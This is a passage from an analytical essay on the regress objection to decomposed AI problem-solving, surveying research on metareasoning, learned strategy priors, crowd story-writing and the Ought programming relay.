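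Nothing guarantees that r is small. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, a thesis by Can Eren Sezener, argues that getting the best result at one level takes a lot of work at the next. One reason is that the number of situations and choices grows at each level. A planner with ten actions has ten options, but when it decides what to think about, it can consider any of those actions in many orders and for any length of time. If every level had to be optimal, r would tend to be above 1. The work can shrink from one level to the next only if the node accepts rougher answers higher up, which is reasonable only if the stakes shrink too.

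### Twenty calls again

Harth's model, in which each answer multiplies progress by 1 + c, gives a rough idea of how good a meta-question has to be to be worth asking. Harth didn't include meta-questions, but they are simple to add if we assume that they make no progress themselves and only raise c for later questions.

If a node with 20 calls and c = 0.1 uses every second call on a meta-question, it has ten calls left for the problem. To do as well as it would without meta-questions, it needs

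(1 + c)¹⁰ = 1.1²⁰, so 1 + c = 1.1² = 1.21.

The meta-questions are worth asking only if they raise c above 0.21, so each answer must help more than twice as much. If a level-2 question also precedes each level-1 question, every step on the problem takes three calls, and c must exceed 1.1³ − 1 = 0.331.

| Meta-questions | Calls left for the problem | c needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.100 |
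| One at the start | 19 | 0.106 |
| One at level 2 and one at level 1, both at the start | 18 | 0.112 |
| One before every four steps | 16 | 0.127 |
| One before every step | 10 | 0.210 |
| Two before every step, at levels 2 and 1 | 6 or 7 | 0.331 |

How often the node asks matters more than how many levels it uses. Two questions at the start are worthwhile if they raise c by just over a tenth of its value. Asking once every few steps is a compromise that designers of AI agents also use. For example, *Learning When to Plan* (2025) includes instructions that make a language-model agent write a plan at regular intervals.

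Success at level 1 also makes level 2 harder to justify. Suppose a level-1 question before every step raises c to 0.5, so that the node reaches 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Adding a level-2 question each time would then be worthwhile only if it raised c above about 0.84, because its calls would otherwise go to a process that already works well.

These figures have all the weaknesses of Harth's model, including its assumption that c is constant. Harth's point that good questions come from earlier answers also gives reason to doubt that advice given at the start will stay useful for 19 calls.

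### Planning time and solving time

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked out how a computer should divide its time between planning a solution and carrying it out. They wrote the total as

t = tₑ + tₘ + tₘₘ,

where tₑ is the time for solving, tₘ is the time for planning, and tₘₘ is the time for deciding how to divide the other two. These correspond to levels 0, 1 and 2. They treated tₘₘ as a small constant, because a computer can find the best division by putting a few numbers into a formula.

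Their simplest case has no planning, only a decision about when to stop. After t seconds, the answer is worth 1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ, which rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1. Each second of delay costs c, and here c is a cost and not the gain in Harth's model. The best time to stop is

t = ln(k/c)/k.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the best time is 9.16 seconds and the net value is 0.23. If c, the value lost per second of delay, doubles to 0.08, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. Horvitz and Breese allowed 0.01 seconds for the calculation, which reduces the value by only 0.0004 when c = 0.04.

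The same formulas give a reason for the stakes to shrink. Near the best stopping time, the curve of net value is almost flat, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. With the lower penalty for delay, stopping one second too early or too late loses about 0.002, and being two seconds off loses about 0.008. A rough answer to "how long should I think?" therefore gets most of the benefit. Choosing between left and right in a maze has no such flat region, because the choice can't be only slightly wrong.

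Horvitz and Breese showed that when planning can speed up solving, a computer should plan until one more second of planning saves only one second of solving if the goal is to finish as early as possible. Suppose a computer needs 23 seconds to get 90% of the full value without a plan, and each second of planning adds 100% of its original solving speed. It should plan for 3.8 seconds and solve for 4.8, for a total of 8.6 seconds. If each second of planning adds only 4% of the original speed, even the first second saves less than a second of solving, so the computer should start solving immediately.

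In the first of these cases, level 1 takes about 80% as long as level 0, so r is far from 0.1. In another of their models, the ideal planning time can be longer than the solving time. The total stays small because the next level up takes almost no time.

But level 2 takes little computation only because people derived the formula in advance. Using it also requires knowing how much a second of planning speeds up the solving. Horvitz and Breese were still measuring this for one kind of problem, and they expected it to be uncertain in some cases. A node with an unfamiliar problem has no such measurement, so it can use the formula only with a guess.

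### How many ways of thinking are worth having?

Having fewer options to choose from also keeps the effort at level 1 low. Psychologists often describe human thought as combining a fast, error-prone system with a slower, more accurate one. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, asked how many such systems an agent should have if choosing between them takes effort. They modelled both a single decision between two alternatives and the planning of a series of actions with uncertain results.

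In both settings, the best number of systems depended on how much the agent's problems varied and how much effort it took to choose a system. When two systems were best, one was fast but error-prone and the other was slow but accurate. Their later paper, *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* (2021), found a plausible range of conditions in which the best fast system doesn't deliberate at all.

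An example shows why both factors matter. Suppose a right answer is worth 20 calls. A quick method uses one call but solves only easy problems, and a careful method uses ten and solves them all. If 80% of problems are easy, the quick method alone nets an average of 15 calls per problem, and the careful method alone nets 10. An agent that always knew which to use would net 17.2. Having both adds only 2.2 calls, so if choosing between them takes three, the agent should keep just the quick method. If only half the problems are easy, the better single method nets 10 and the pair nets 14.5, so having both adds 4.5 calls, which is more than the three needed to choose.

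For a decomposed search, this is an argument for giving nodes a short menu of options, such as "answer directly", "split the question" and "list approaches", instead of having them ask an open-ended "how should I decide what to try?" every time. The designer then does the level-2 work once for many problems. But the menu helps only if at least one option suits the problem, and the designer has to judge that before seeing the problem.

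### Choosing what to simulate

In a thesis, Sezener argues that some metareasoning can work better than either none or perfect metareasoning, and tests this idea in planning programs. These programs simulate possible futures before acting, and differ in how they choose what to simulate next. Sezener's programs estimated how much each possible simulation would improve the plan, which is called its value of computation, and ran the one with the highest estimate.

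In one test, a program chose left or right at the top of a branching tree with uncertain rewards at the ends of its branches. A version of Sezener's method made better first choices than every rival when rewards at nearby ends tended to be similar. When the rewards were unrelated, it tied with one rival and beat the others. In a small game of peg solitaire, the same version did best with few simulations. With many simulations, a second version, which took into account that it could learn more later, matched the best rival.

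Each program received the same number of simulations, but the comparison didn't count the work of choosing them. Sezener acknowledged that the programs differed a lot in how much work this took, and that the second version needed a great deal of computation. The tests therefore show that choosing simulations well can improve a plan. They don't show that the improvement is worth the extra computation, which is the important question for a node whose meta-questions use the same calls as everything else.

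The programs saved work by using the slow calculation only near the top of the tree and a quick rule further down, where a choice affects the result less. The stakes here shrink with depth in the tree, not with level. Choosing the tenth move of a plan may matter less than choosing the first, but both questions are about the problem itself, so they are at the same level. Deciding how to choose the first move is a higher-level question, and it could still matter a great deal.

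### A tower of corrections

Better evidence about levels comes from training neural networks. Training changes a network's internal numbers in small steps, and somebody has to set the step size. In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) let a second process adjust the step size during training. The second process has its own step size, which a third process can adjust, and so on.

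With a fixed step size of 0.01, a network reached 77.48% accuracy. When a second process, also set to 0.01, adjusted the step size, accuracy rose to 88.35% with no measurable increase in running time. The step size ended at 0.145, and a new run that used this value from the start reached 88.81%. Compared with that run, a poor choice at the first level lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, but leaving the second level at its default lowered it by only about half a point. By this measure, g is 96%. Chandra and colleagues also found that towers with more levels were significantly less sensitive to the setting at the top.

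This is what we would expect if the reply is right, but the conditions were unusually good. After every step, a calculation shows whether a slightly larger or smaller step would have been better, so the process can correct a bad setting gradually. The answer is also a number, and a nearby number works almost as well. A node that has chosen to estimate the dimes by volume gets no such signal after each call, and it can't move gradually from that approach to counting the dimes in a jar.

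### When the default gets nowhere

The reply fails when the usual way of choosing gains nothing. Suppose the default approach to a problem is worth 0 and the right approach is worth 100. Then the full 100 is at stake at level 1. In Harth's model, a node whose default approach has c = 0 stays at a progress of 1 however many calls it makes. If one meta-question led it to an approach with c = 0.1, its other 19 calls would take it to about 6.1.

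The stakes at level 2 can also be the full 100. Suppose that, by default, the node looks for approaches by recalling similar problems, but the right approach resembles nothing it has seen. The default at level 2 is then also worth 0. If listing everything the node could measure would reveal the right approach, that method is worth 100.

The stakes therefore shrink faster when the node's usual methods suit the problem better. If those methods gain 90% of what is at stake at each level, the stakes fall from 100 to 10 to 1, and the node can safely stop after two or three levels. If they gain only 10%, the stakes fall from 100 to 90 to 81 and stay above 10 through level 22. The regress objection concerns problems that nobody knows how to split, and the usual methods are likely to gain least on those problems.

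High stakes alone don't make a question worth asking. Even when everything depends on the choice of approach, a node may have no way of improving that choice. The value of computation is then negative, and the node should guess. That guess ends the chain of questions, even though much depends on it.

If the node can improve its choice, it may be best to use most of the budget on level 1. Horvitz and Breese noted that using a large share of the total on metareasoning is sometimes best. If the right approach takes four calls to carry out and every other approach is worthless, a node with 50 calls can reasonably use up to 46 of them to find it. Level 1 then uses 11.5 times as many calls as the work on the problem, and a mistake at level 2 could waste all 46.

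## Can learned priors answer without another question?

A node may not have to deliberate about its approach if experience has taught it what tends to work. Most adults who read the bathtub question think of dividing one volume by another and simply start. They have a learned prior, a tendency acquired from earlier problems to rate some approaches as more promising before any deliberation.

Learned priors answer version (a) of the objection, because recognising an approach doesn't require another question. They also help with version (b), since a good record gives the node a reason to trust the hunch it stops at. On familiar problems they help with version (c) too, because somebody has already found out what works. But earlier experience may not help much on problems that nobody knows how to split.

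### Learning which computation to run

Calculating the value of computation exactly usually takes far too much work. Callaway and colleagues designed an algorithm, Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS), that learns to estimate it. In their main example, an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. A supercomputer can simulate the damage to one city at a time, and the manager must choose which city to simulate next.

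Evacuating a city counts as a loss of 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits hard counts as a loss of 20, so evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of serious damage is above 5%. The manager initially puts that chance at 10% for every city. One reassuring simulation lowers it to exactly 5%, where evacuating and staying are equally good. A single simulation therefore gains nothing, and the short-sighted rule gives it a value of 0. But a second reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 3.3%, where staying is better. Two simulations together gain 0.285 on average.

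BMPS can avoid this mistake because it also considers what further computations might achieve. It works as follows:

1. For each possible computation, calculate the gain from running it and then deciding immediately. In the example this is 0.
2. Calculate the gain from knowing everything that the computation is relevant to. Knowing the true chance of damage in one city would gain 0.66.
3. Calculate the gain from knowing everything about the whole problem. With ten cities this is 6.6.
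4. Take a weighted average of the three gains and subtract a multiple of the computation's cost.
5. Run the computation with the highest result, update the estimates and repeat. Stop when no result is above zero or time runs out.

The true value before costs should lie between the first gain and the third, because the best series of computations gains at least as much as one computation and at most as much as perfect knowledge. The algorithm learns where in this range to put its estimate. It tries a set of weights on many practice problems, records the average score, uses the scores so far to pick another set, and keeps the best set. Since the three weights must add up to 1, it has to find only two of them and the multiple for the cost.

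In one test, a program had to choose between two to five options with unknown chances of success, and could simulate any of them first. BMPS scored 0.654 on average, close to the 0.660 of the best possible policy. The short-sighted rule scored 0.60, and always simulating for as long as possible scored 0.20. A standard deep-learning method scored only 0.58 with more than five times as much training. BMPS also beat the short-sighted rule at planning a series of moves, scoring 0.392 per move to the rule's 0.307.

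In the tornado example, BMPS took a few milliseconds to make each choice. Callaway and colleagues allowed 3.6 seconds to be safe, which still reduced the number of simulations that fit in 24 hours by at most one. BMPS led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations equally between the cities, whether a simulation took 15 minutes or 16 hours. BMPS learned its weights on problems with 20 cities, but they also worked for 10 and 30.

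A learned rule can answer a level-1 question in almost no time, but BMPS needs an exact model of what each computation might reveal. The manager knows that a simulation will either show serious damage or not, and knows how each result would change the odds. When a node's question is how to approach a problem, it can't list the possible answers in advance, so it can't calculate any of the three gains.

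### Learning which strategy suits which problem

People often choose between whole strategies rather than single computations. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, modelled how people might learn to make this choice. Oh and Gobet (2025) explain in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* that the person in this model learns to predict which strategy suits each type of problem. For example, a shopper might learn that rounding prices works well for checking whether they have enough money, but not for checking their change. When a similar problem comes up, the shopper can use the strategy they predict will work best without first asking how to choose one.

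In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested the same kind of learning in a small language model. They used two types of arithmetic problem, written in unfamiliar symbols so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. In ordinary numbers, a problem of the first type might be "Start with 7, add 3 and double the result. What do you get?" One of the second type might be "I add 3 to a number, double the result and get 20. What was the number?" Working forwards suits the first type, and working backwards from 20 suits the second.

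The researchers first trained the model on solutions that used each strategy half the time, regardless of the problem, so it learned both but picked between them at random. Then they used reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely, and scored each attempt only on its final answer. On problems with six to nine steps, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. Most of the improvement came from matching the strategy to the problem, which the model learned in about 40 training steps.

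Models that had learned only one strategy didn't discover the other. After the same reinforcement learning, the model that could only work forwards solved 99.3% of the first type of problem but 11.0% of the second. The model that could only work backwards solved 96.0% of the second type but 11.6% of the first.

### Training models to ration their thinking

Another level-1 question is how long to think. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to answer this question with the first token (a word or part of a word) of its response. The model could choose to answer as quickly as possible, think briefly or think at length. A correct answer received a higher reward if it was short, and during training a quick or brief response counted as wrong if it ran past a fixed limit.

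On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, the model's average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while its accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. It usually gave quick answers to the easiest problems and long ones to the hardest, without being told how hard each problem was. On easier school problems that it hadn't trained on, its responses were 76% shorter than the original model's. On harder competition problems, they were only 12% shorter, because most of these need long reasoning.

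Other methods train models to make similar decisions. RaM, which Oh and Gobet describe, rewards a model for how much its reasoning raises the probability of the right answer, minus a penalty for every token. This reward is close to the value of computation. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem will need and whether it is worth attempting when several problems share a fixed number of tokens. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes a separate controller that learns from results alone how to direct a reasoning model, which stays unchanged.

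### A model that suggests what to try

In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of asking "what should I try next?" One model listed up to ten ideas for a mathematics problem, such as drawing a tree diagram, and a second model attempted the problem with each idea.

They first checked an earlier version of this method, which produced only about one idea per problem. Its reported advantage largely disappeared when they compared it with a second model working alone with more varied attempts. The ideas made results slightly worse in 24 of 25 pairings of models. But on problems the second model had failed to solve in 100 attempts, longer lists of ideas raised the share it solved by up to 9.7 percentage points.

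They then trained the smaller model to suggest better ideas. For each problem, the smaller model wrote several lists of ideas, and the larger model attempted the problem many times using each list. Lists that led to correct answers earned a higher score. The larger model stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the suggestions.

The test used 1,000 new problems that the larger model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. With 128 fresh attempts and no suggestions, it solved 19.0% of them at least once. With suggestions from the trained model, it solved 39.2%. The trained model had 7 billion parameters, but its suggestions helped more than those of a 32-billion-parameter model without that training. They also helped an even larger model from a different company.

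This is strong evidence against version (c) as a general claim. A small model that reads a problem once can greatly improve a larger model's next 128 attempts, so a useful suggestion can take far less work than a solution. But a problem counts as solved in this test if any attempt is right, so a node without an answer key would still have to work out which attempt was right.

### Distilling a tree's choices

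Trees of helpers can produce the experience needed to learn such priors. Suppose a tree tries all ten approaches to each of 1,000 problems and records which approach worked. A model trained on these records can then suggest an approach as soon as it reads a problem. This distills the choice of what to try rather than the final answer. The imitator in Christiano and colleagues' toy experiments learned to choose subquestions in a similar way. Rohin Shah recalled that, from early on, Ought had discussed storing strategies for reuse, possibly with the help of machine learning.

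The saving is easy to estimate for the earlier case of ten approaches at four calls each, which takes 22 calls on average in random order. If the model's first suggestion is right 70% of the time, and the node tries the other nine at random when it isn't, the average is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (4 + 20) = 10 calls.

Collecting the records took 40,000 calls. They save 12 calls per problem, so it takes about 3,300 further problems to make up for the calls spent collecting them. Collecting records for a single unusual problem would be a waste.

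Distillation can also pass on bad habits. If a tree reaches a good estimate of the dimes but includes a question about the bathtub's colour, a model that imitates the whole record will learn to ask that question too. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found this effect in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, using puzzles where they could check every step. A model that imitated its own successful attempts improved quickly but then levelled off and kept making many invalid steps. Reinforcement learning eventually did better because it also used the failures. It makes a step less likely if the step is more common in failed attempts at a problem than in successful ones, even if some successful attempts contain it.

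### Writing the strategies down in advance

People can also supply the strategies by hand. William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, described two versions of HCH that would do this. In the "Lookup Table" version, a team writes down 100 million possible questions and, for each one, the subquestions to ask and simple code for combining the answers. A node can look up its question in the table, so it never has to ask what to try.

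In the "Overseer's Manual" version, the team writes general instructions for splitting questions, and the people who act as nodes study them. Saunders compared this to translation. People can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German, but nobody could list a translation for every one. A vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences, so a list of 100 million entries would cover only a tiny fraction of them. The manual relies on readers to recognise which instruction applies, and this recognition is a learned prior.

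Saunders was mainly concerned with safety. He found it hard to trust a large tree of hired workers without this kind of preparation, even if each of them meant well.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, objected that both versions give up one of the attractions of Christiano's approach. The system was supposed to learn to reason in ways that people endorse, so that researchers wouldn't have to find and solve every important problem of reasoning before building it. If the nodes only follow a table or a manual, researchers seem to need to solve those problems first after all.

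Saunders partly agreed. A team using a table needs a way to correct every mistake, which could take a great deal of work. People with a manual can handle some surprises themselves, such as a typo in a question, but they can notice only so much if they see only a little text. He added that a team can make a table more robust by adding entries, such as misspelled versions of each question or 1,000 extra checks for signs of trouble. He thought this might be easier than solving the problems of reasoning formally, but still tricky.

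Dai's objection applies to the regress as well as to safety. The people who write the manual have months to think about level-1 and level-2 questions, while a node has 15 minutes, so their instructions should be much better than anything the node could work out. But they have to write them before they see the problem, and a kind of problem that nobody has met before is not as easy to anticipate as a typo.

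### Does the regress move into training?

Training doesn't restart the chain of questions, because a model can try an approach, receive a score and adjust without a further question about how to decide what to try. But much of the work moves into training. If the model that suggests ideas writes eight lists for a training problem, and the larger model makes 128 attempts with each list, that problem takes 1,024 attempts.

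The people who design the training also answer some of the higher-level questions. Kassenaar and colleagues first tried to train a model to choose between short and long thinking on number puzzles, but within 30 to 50 training steps it always chose the same one. Longer thinking solved hardly any extra puzzles, so the model had no useful difference to learn. They then switched to problems of more varied difficulty, set hard limits on length, made the model practise every option at the start, and added a correction to stop one option from taking over. In making these changes, they answered the question "how should the model learn to decide?" by deliberation as well as trial and error. As with a short menu of options, the designers do this work once for many problems.

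Trial and error also needs an occasional success. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order turns 40718 into 07184 and then 37184. The models could do each operation almost perfectly but had never seen the two combined.

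On new problems that combined the operations, all three models failed in all 64 attempts. Qu then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct solutions. Two of the models still solved nothing. The third rose to 47.6%, and according to its records, it had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once by chance. When Qu gave the other two 100 worked examples of combined operations before the reinforcement learning, they reached 45.2% and 31.1%.

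If no node in the tree ever happens to find a good approach, there is nothing to distil. A node has the same difficulty with a search that gives no feedback until the end, and more frequent signals can help in both cases. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that training can teach behaviour the original model almost never produces, provided the rewards are frequent and accurate enough.

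### Problems unlike the training set

A learned prior can be safe to follow even when it is wrong about a new problem. In the example with ten approaches, suppose the problems change and the model's first suggestion is right only 5% of the time, which is worse than chance. A node that tries the suggestion and then goes through the other nine takes 23 calls on average, only one more than it would without the model. The harm is much greater if the node never reconsiders. Oh and Gobet cite a finding that language models lose nearly 20% of their performance when they start with a poor approach, and that checking their work afterwards rarely makes up for the loss. The harm is greater still if a search needs many right choices in a row, as in the 20-choice example.

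The priors in these experiments transferred, but not very far. The suggestions that Labiad and colleagues trained also helped on a different set of mathematics problems, and the model that rationed its thinking transferred from one kind of mathematics to another. Transfer can be uneven even within one kind of problem. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues used only short problems for reinforcement learning, the model with both strategies later solved 91.5% of longer problems of the first type but only 32.2% of the second type.

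Explicit meta-questions may still help systems that already have good priors. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compares agents that reason separately about what work to do next with agents that don't. The agents that reasoned separately did better in every comparison at the main budgets, across four sets of tasks and three leading models.

### Can a prior find a new kind of approach?

The evidence is mixed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge, and their model didn't learn to chain problems together unless it had already seen short chains. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can produce steps a model never saw in training. In their puzzles, a model shortens a string of letters by replacing groups of letters with single letters. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". The model had practised only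 single replacements like these, and the hardest puzzles needed too many of them to fit within the length limit.

On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the 32 puzzles in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve puzzles at these levels within 16 attempts because it had learned shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" directly. A larger language model learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits. It also used one type of shortcut that no training example had required, and did so correctly on seven of nine circuits.

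These shortcuts are new steps, but they compress steps the model could already do. Someone who has always estimated by volume could get faster this way without ever thinking to count the dimes in a jar. Models that had rarely seen several replacements in a row didn't reliably develop shortcuts, even when they had seen just as many in total.

The training also included easier puzzles, 60% of which the model could solve within the length limit using single replacements. It could probably discover shortcuts on those and then apply them to harder ones, which would explain how it came to solve problems it had never solved before. These experiments used small models, so they don't show how far larger ones can get by training on easier problems first, and GPT-6 Astra has already proved a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture. But this method needs a series of problems that runs from ones the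 model can solve to ones it can't. When nobody knows how to split a problem, somebody first has to work out which easier problems belong in the series.

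## What happens when people or AI systems choose the next step in pieces?

To test the regress objection directly, researchers would need workers who each see only a small part of a problem and choose what to try next themselves. They would also need a second group that follows a default rule and does the same amount of work. The closest trials all lack at least one of these features.

### A story written by a crowd

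Crowdsourcing researchers were studying how to split tasks before Christiano described HCH. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, they can pay hundreds of strangers to do tasks of a few minutes each, but somebody has to divide the work. Two early systems, CrowdForge and Turkomatic, let the workers help divide it. According to *Mechanical Novel* (Kim, Sterman and colleagues, 2017), the workers strayed from the goal unless an expert intervened or had already made the first split.

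In their own system, which wrote short stories, Kim and colleagues let workers choose a new goal in every round. The workers first drafted a story of six scenes, voting for the best of five candidates for each scene. They then repeated these steps:

1. Workers read the whole story. Each writes one thing they like, one thing they wish were different, and one suggestion that begins with "What if".
2. Other workers vote for the critique they agree with most, and its "What if" becomes the goal.
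3. Ten workers vote on which scenes have to change and suggest a change to each. Any scene with at least four votes is open for editing.
4. New workers vote for the best suggestion for each open scene.
5. Others rewrite those scenes, and a final vote picks the best versions.

The first two steps answer the level-1 question "what should we try next?", and the next two split that answer into small tasks.

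A second group of workers revised the same five first drafts step by step. They voted on which scenes to edit and then edited them without a shared goal. After five rounds, 215 readers each compared one pair of finished stories:

| Which story... | Votes for step-by-step revision | Votes for Mechanical Novel |
|---|---|---|
| did you like better overall? | 82 | 133 |
| has a more complete plot? | 67 | 145 |
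| uses better imagery? | 52 | 162 |
| is more coherent? | 98 | 115 |
| has fewer grammar and spelling mistakes? | 130 | 82 |

The difference in coherence could easily be chance. The other differences are too large to be chance if each vote counts as separate evidence, but there were only five pairs of stories, so one or two that happened to turn out well could explain much of the result. The Mechanical Novel stories were also 62% longer on average, which leaves more room for imagery. Choosing goals was extra work, so the comparison doesn't show that it was a better use of the workers' time than more editing.

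A second test used six versions of a story by an experienced writer, each with one deliberate fault. One version ended abruptly by revealing that it had all been a dream. With goal-setting, 61% of votes picked out the part that needed changing, compared with 30% without it. For spelling and grammar mistakes, the figures were 9% and 50%. So choosing a goal drew the workers' attention to large faults and away from small ones. But workers didn't always fix the faults they found. When the story had unnecessary characters, 70% of the votes with goal-setting picked the right scenes, but none of the four edits solved the problem.

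Version (c) of the objection, in which a meta-question is as hard as the problem, doesn't fit this case well, because a worker could suggest a goal in one sentence, while reaching it could mean rewriting several scenes. The workers who had no goal-setting step also seemed to want one. In their feedback on editing tasks, they criticised the story as a whole 15 times, compared with three times among workers who had the step.

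But no worker had to ask "how should we decide what to try?", because Kim and colleagues had already answered that, after trying two other answers. In one early version, workers agreed on an outline before writing, then stuck to it so strictly that they explored few alternatives. In another, they chose a theme or moral, usually a reasonable one, but had trouble turning it into changes to the text. These trials were informal, but they suggest that the choice at level 2 mattered a lot, since similar workers did much better with one way of choosing a goal than with the other two. They also fit Harth's view that good questions come from earlier answers, because workers found useful goals once they had a draft to criticise.

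The largest difference from a decomposed search is that every worker could read the whole story, which is why Kim and colleagues kept the stories short. They suggested that a longer work might need the same method at several levels, with workers first agreeing on the overall structure and then expanding each chapter, but they didn't test this. They also noted that the method only works if workers can judge what they read. Most people can tell when a story ends too suddenly, but few could compare a research paper with the existing literature.

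### Programming in ten-minute turns

In a trial connected with Ought, workers had much less time to understand the whole problem. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing programs. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A relay ended when a player computed the right answer.

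The players started 40 problems and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so the problems were probably far easier than the textbook exercise in Harth's prediction.

Even so, the result is weaker evidence against splitting than it first appears. The players worked for 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the 40 problems had five players or fewer, which meant at most 50 minutes of work. A lone programmer would have failed on some of these in that time too. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relays with solo work, and concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient. Goldhaber later commented that the failures could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software, and that he couldn't conclude much about the larger question.

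The details of individual relays are more informative. One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step. A few times, this player spent all ten minutes reading the problem and what others had tried. The player made the most progress when someone had already written down a step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. In the longest relay, 41 players spent almost seven hours on one problem and failed, probably in part because of a mistake in a single line of code. Finding the mistake would have required understanding both the problem and the program, which was hard in ten minutes.

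Some players began answering meta-questions without being told to. They labelled their notes so that later players would know what to skip, and they used whole turns to tidy the document and write out next steps. One participant remembered at least one document containing a plan for some players to do nothing but organise. Such a plan answers a level-2 question because it settles how the group will decide what to do next.

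A simple calculation shows why such a plan could be worth the time it takes. Suppose each turn adds notes that take half a minute to read. The first player has ten minutes for the problem, the second has nine and a half, and the 21st has none. However many people join, they can never spend more than 105 minutes in total on the problem. Now suppose every fifth player uses the whole turn to cut the notes down to one minute of reading. Over the first 20 turns, the other players have 136 minutes for the problem, and the relay can continue after that. The plan's weakness is that the one-minute summary may leave out something a later player needs.

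Advice to the next person can also do harm. Goldhaber and Evans pointed to a study in which people took turns improving how they used a tool and could pass on only limited information. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse. The study's researchers suspected that the theory discouraged experimentation.

### What critics and supporters made of the relay

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought the relay's failure was predictable, because companies already show how badly people split problems. He had heard from a participant that players kept repeating each other's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. A success like that is evidence of one programmer's skill and doesn't show that splitting works. But Goldhaber and Evans give an example of a problem that players solved by building quickly on each other's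 work, so not every success happened the way the participant described.

Rohin Shah, who was more hopeful about iterated amplification, also expected poor results. Before anyone played, he predicted that one hard problem would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, or over 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, although the fifth player might ignore the first four and solve it alone. Since both men expected the relay to struggle, its failure does little to settle their disagreement.

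They disagreed about whether copies of an AI model would have the same difficulties. Shah argued that a company has to teach its way of working to every employee, whereas developers who use one model for every node have to teach it only once. If learning a good procedure takes 100 hours, 1,000 employees need 100,000 hours in total, but 1,000 copies of a model need only 100. Wentworth accepted this point and added that if proposals such as HCH depend on it, it should be more central to them, and researchers should already be testing it on people. The relay didn't test it, because most players worked on only a few problems and had little chance to develop a shared procedure.

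Another difference, Wei Dai argued, is that employees have conflicting interests and copies of the same person don't. Wentworth replied that the start-ups he had worked at, with about 20 people who broadly shared a goal, still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house whose members spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating what they were allowed to do. They then agreed that everybody could do as they liked but would pay the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. The housemates had trusted each other from the start, but this rule still greatly reduced the negotiation. So people can find it hard to decide together even without a conflict of interest, and a simple rule can replace much of the deliberation.

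An engineer in the same discussion said that, in his experience, ten people can design a better device than one person can, but only if they explain things to each other constantly and all understand most of the design. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm elsewhere in the device. A node that knows only about the laser can't suggest this, however many meta-questions it asks and however well its helpers answer them, so the question has to come from somebody who knows more about the device.

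Wentworth also argued that examples of successful splitting prove little, because one part that nobody can split may be enough to stop a whole project. If a project has 50 parts, and each has an independent 98% chance of being splittable, the chance that all of them are is only 36%. A designer could give a part that can't be split to a single worker for a month, but that would give up the short time limit, which Ought's safety argument relied on.

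### Models that work in steps

Language models can benefit greatly from splitting a problem when they don't have to choose the split. In an early test on the blog of the research group EleutherAI, GPT-3 evaluated arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. At the lowest depth, it got 66% right when it worked in several steps and 15% when it answered directly. At depth 3, the figures were 17% and 2%. Splitting helped at every depth, but accuracy fell sharply as the expressions got deeper, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. This pattern is still useful, though the model is now very old. The brackets fix the order of the steps, as in the multiplication 351 × 5019, so the test doesn't count against premise 2 of the objection.

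Labiad and colleagues trained a model to give suggestions that roughly doubled a second model's success rate. This is better evidence about choosing the next step, because one worker usefully answered "what should I try next?" for another. But the second model then attempted the whole problem, so the experiment tested advice from a separate model, not a full split. Gandhi and colleagues trained agents to delegate to copies of themselves, which is closer to HCH in structure. Because these agents learned to delegate through training, they too depend on a learned prior and don't show what a tree could do by deliberation alone.

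### Models with a whole research task

If models chose well on open-ended tasks when they could see the whole task, a tree of them would at least start from good level-1 answers. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether they do, using its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round with six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

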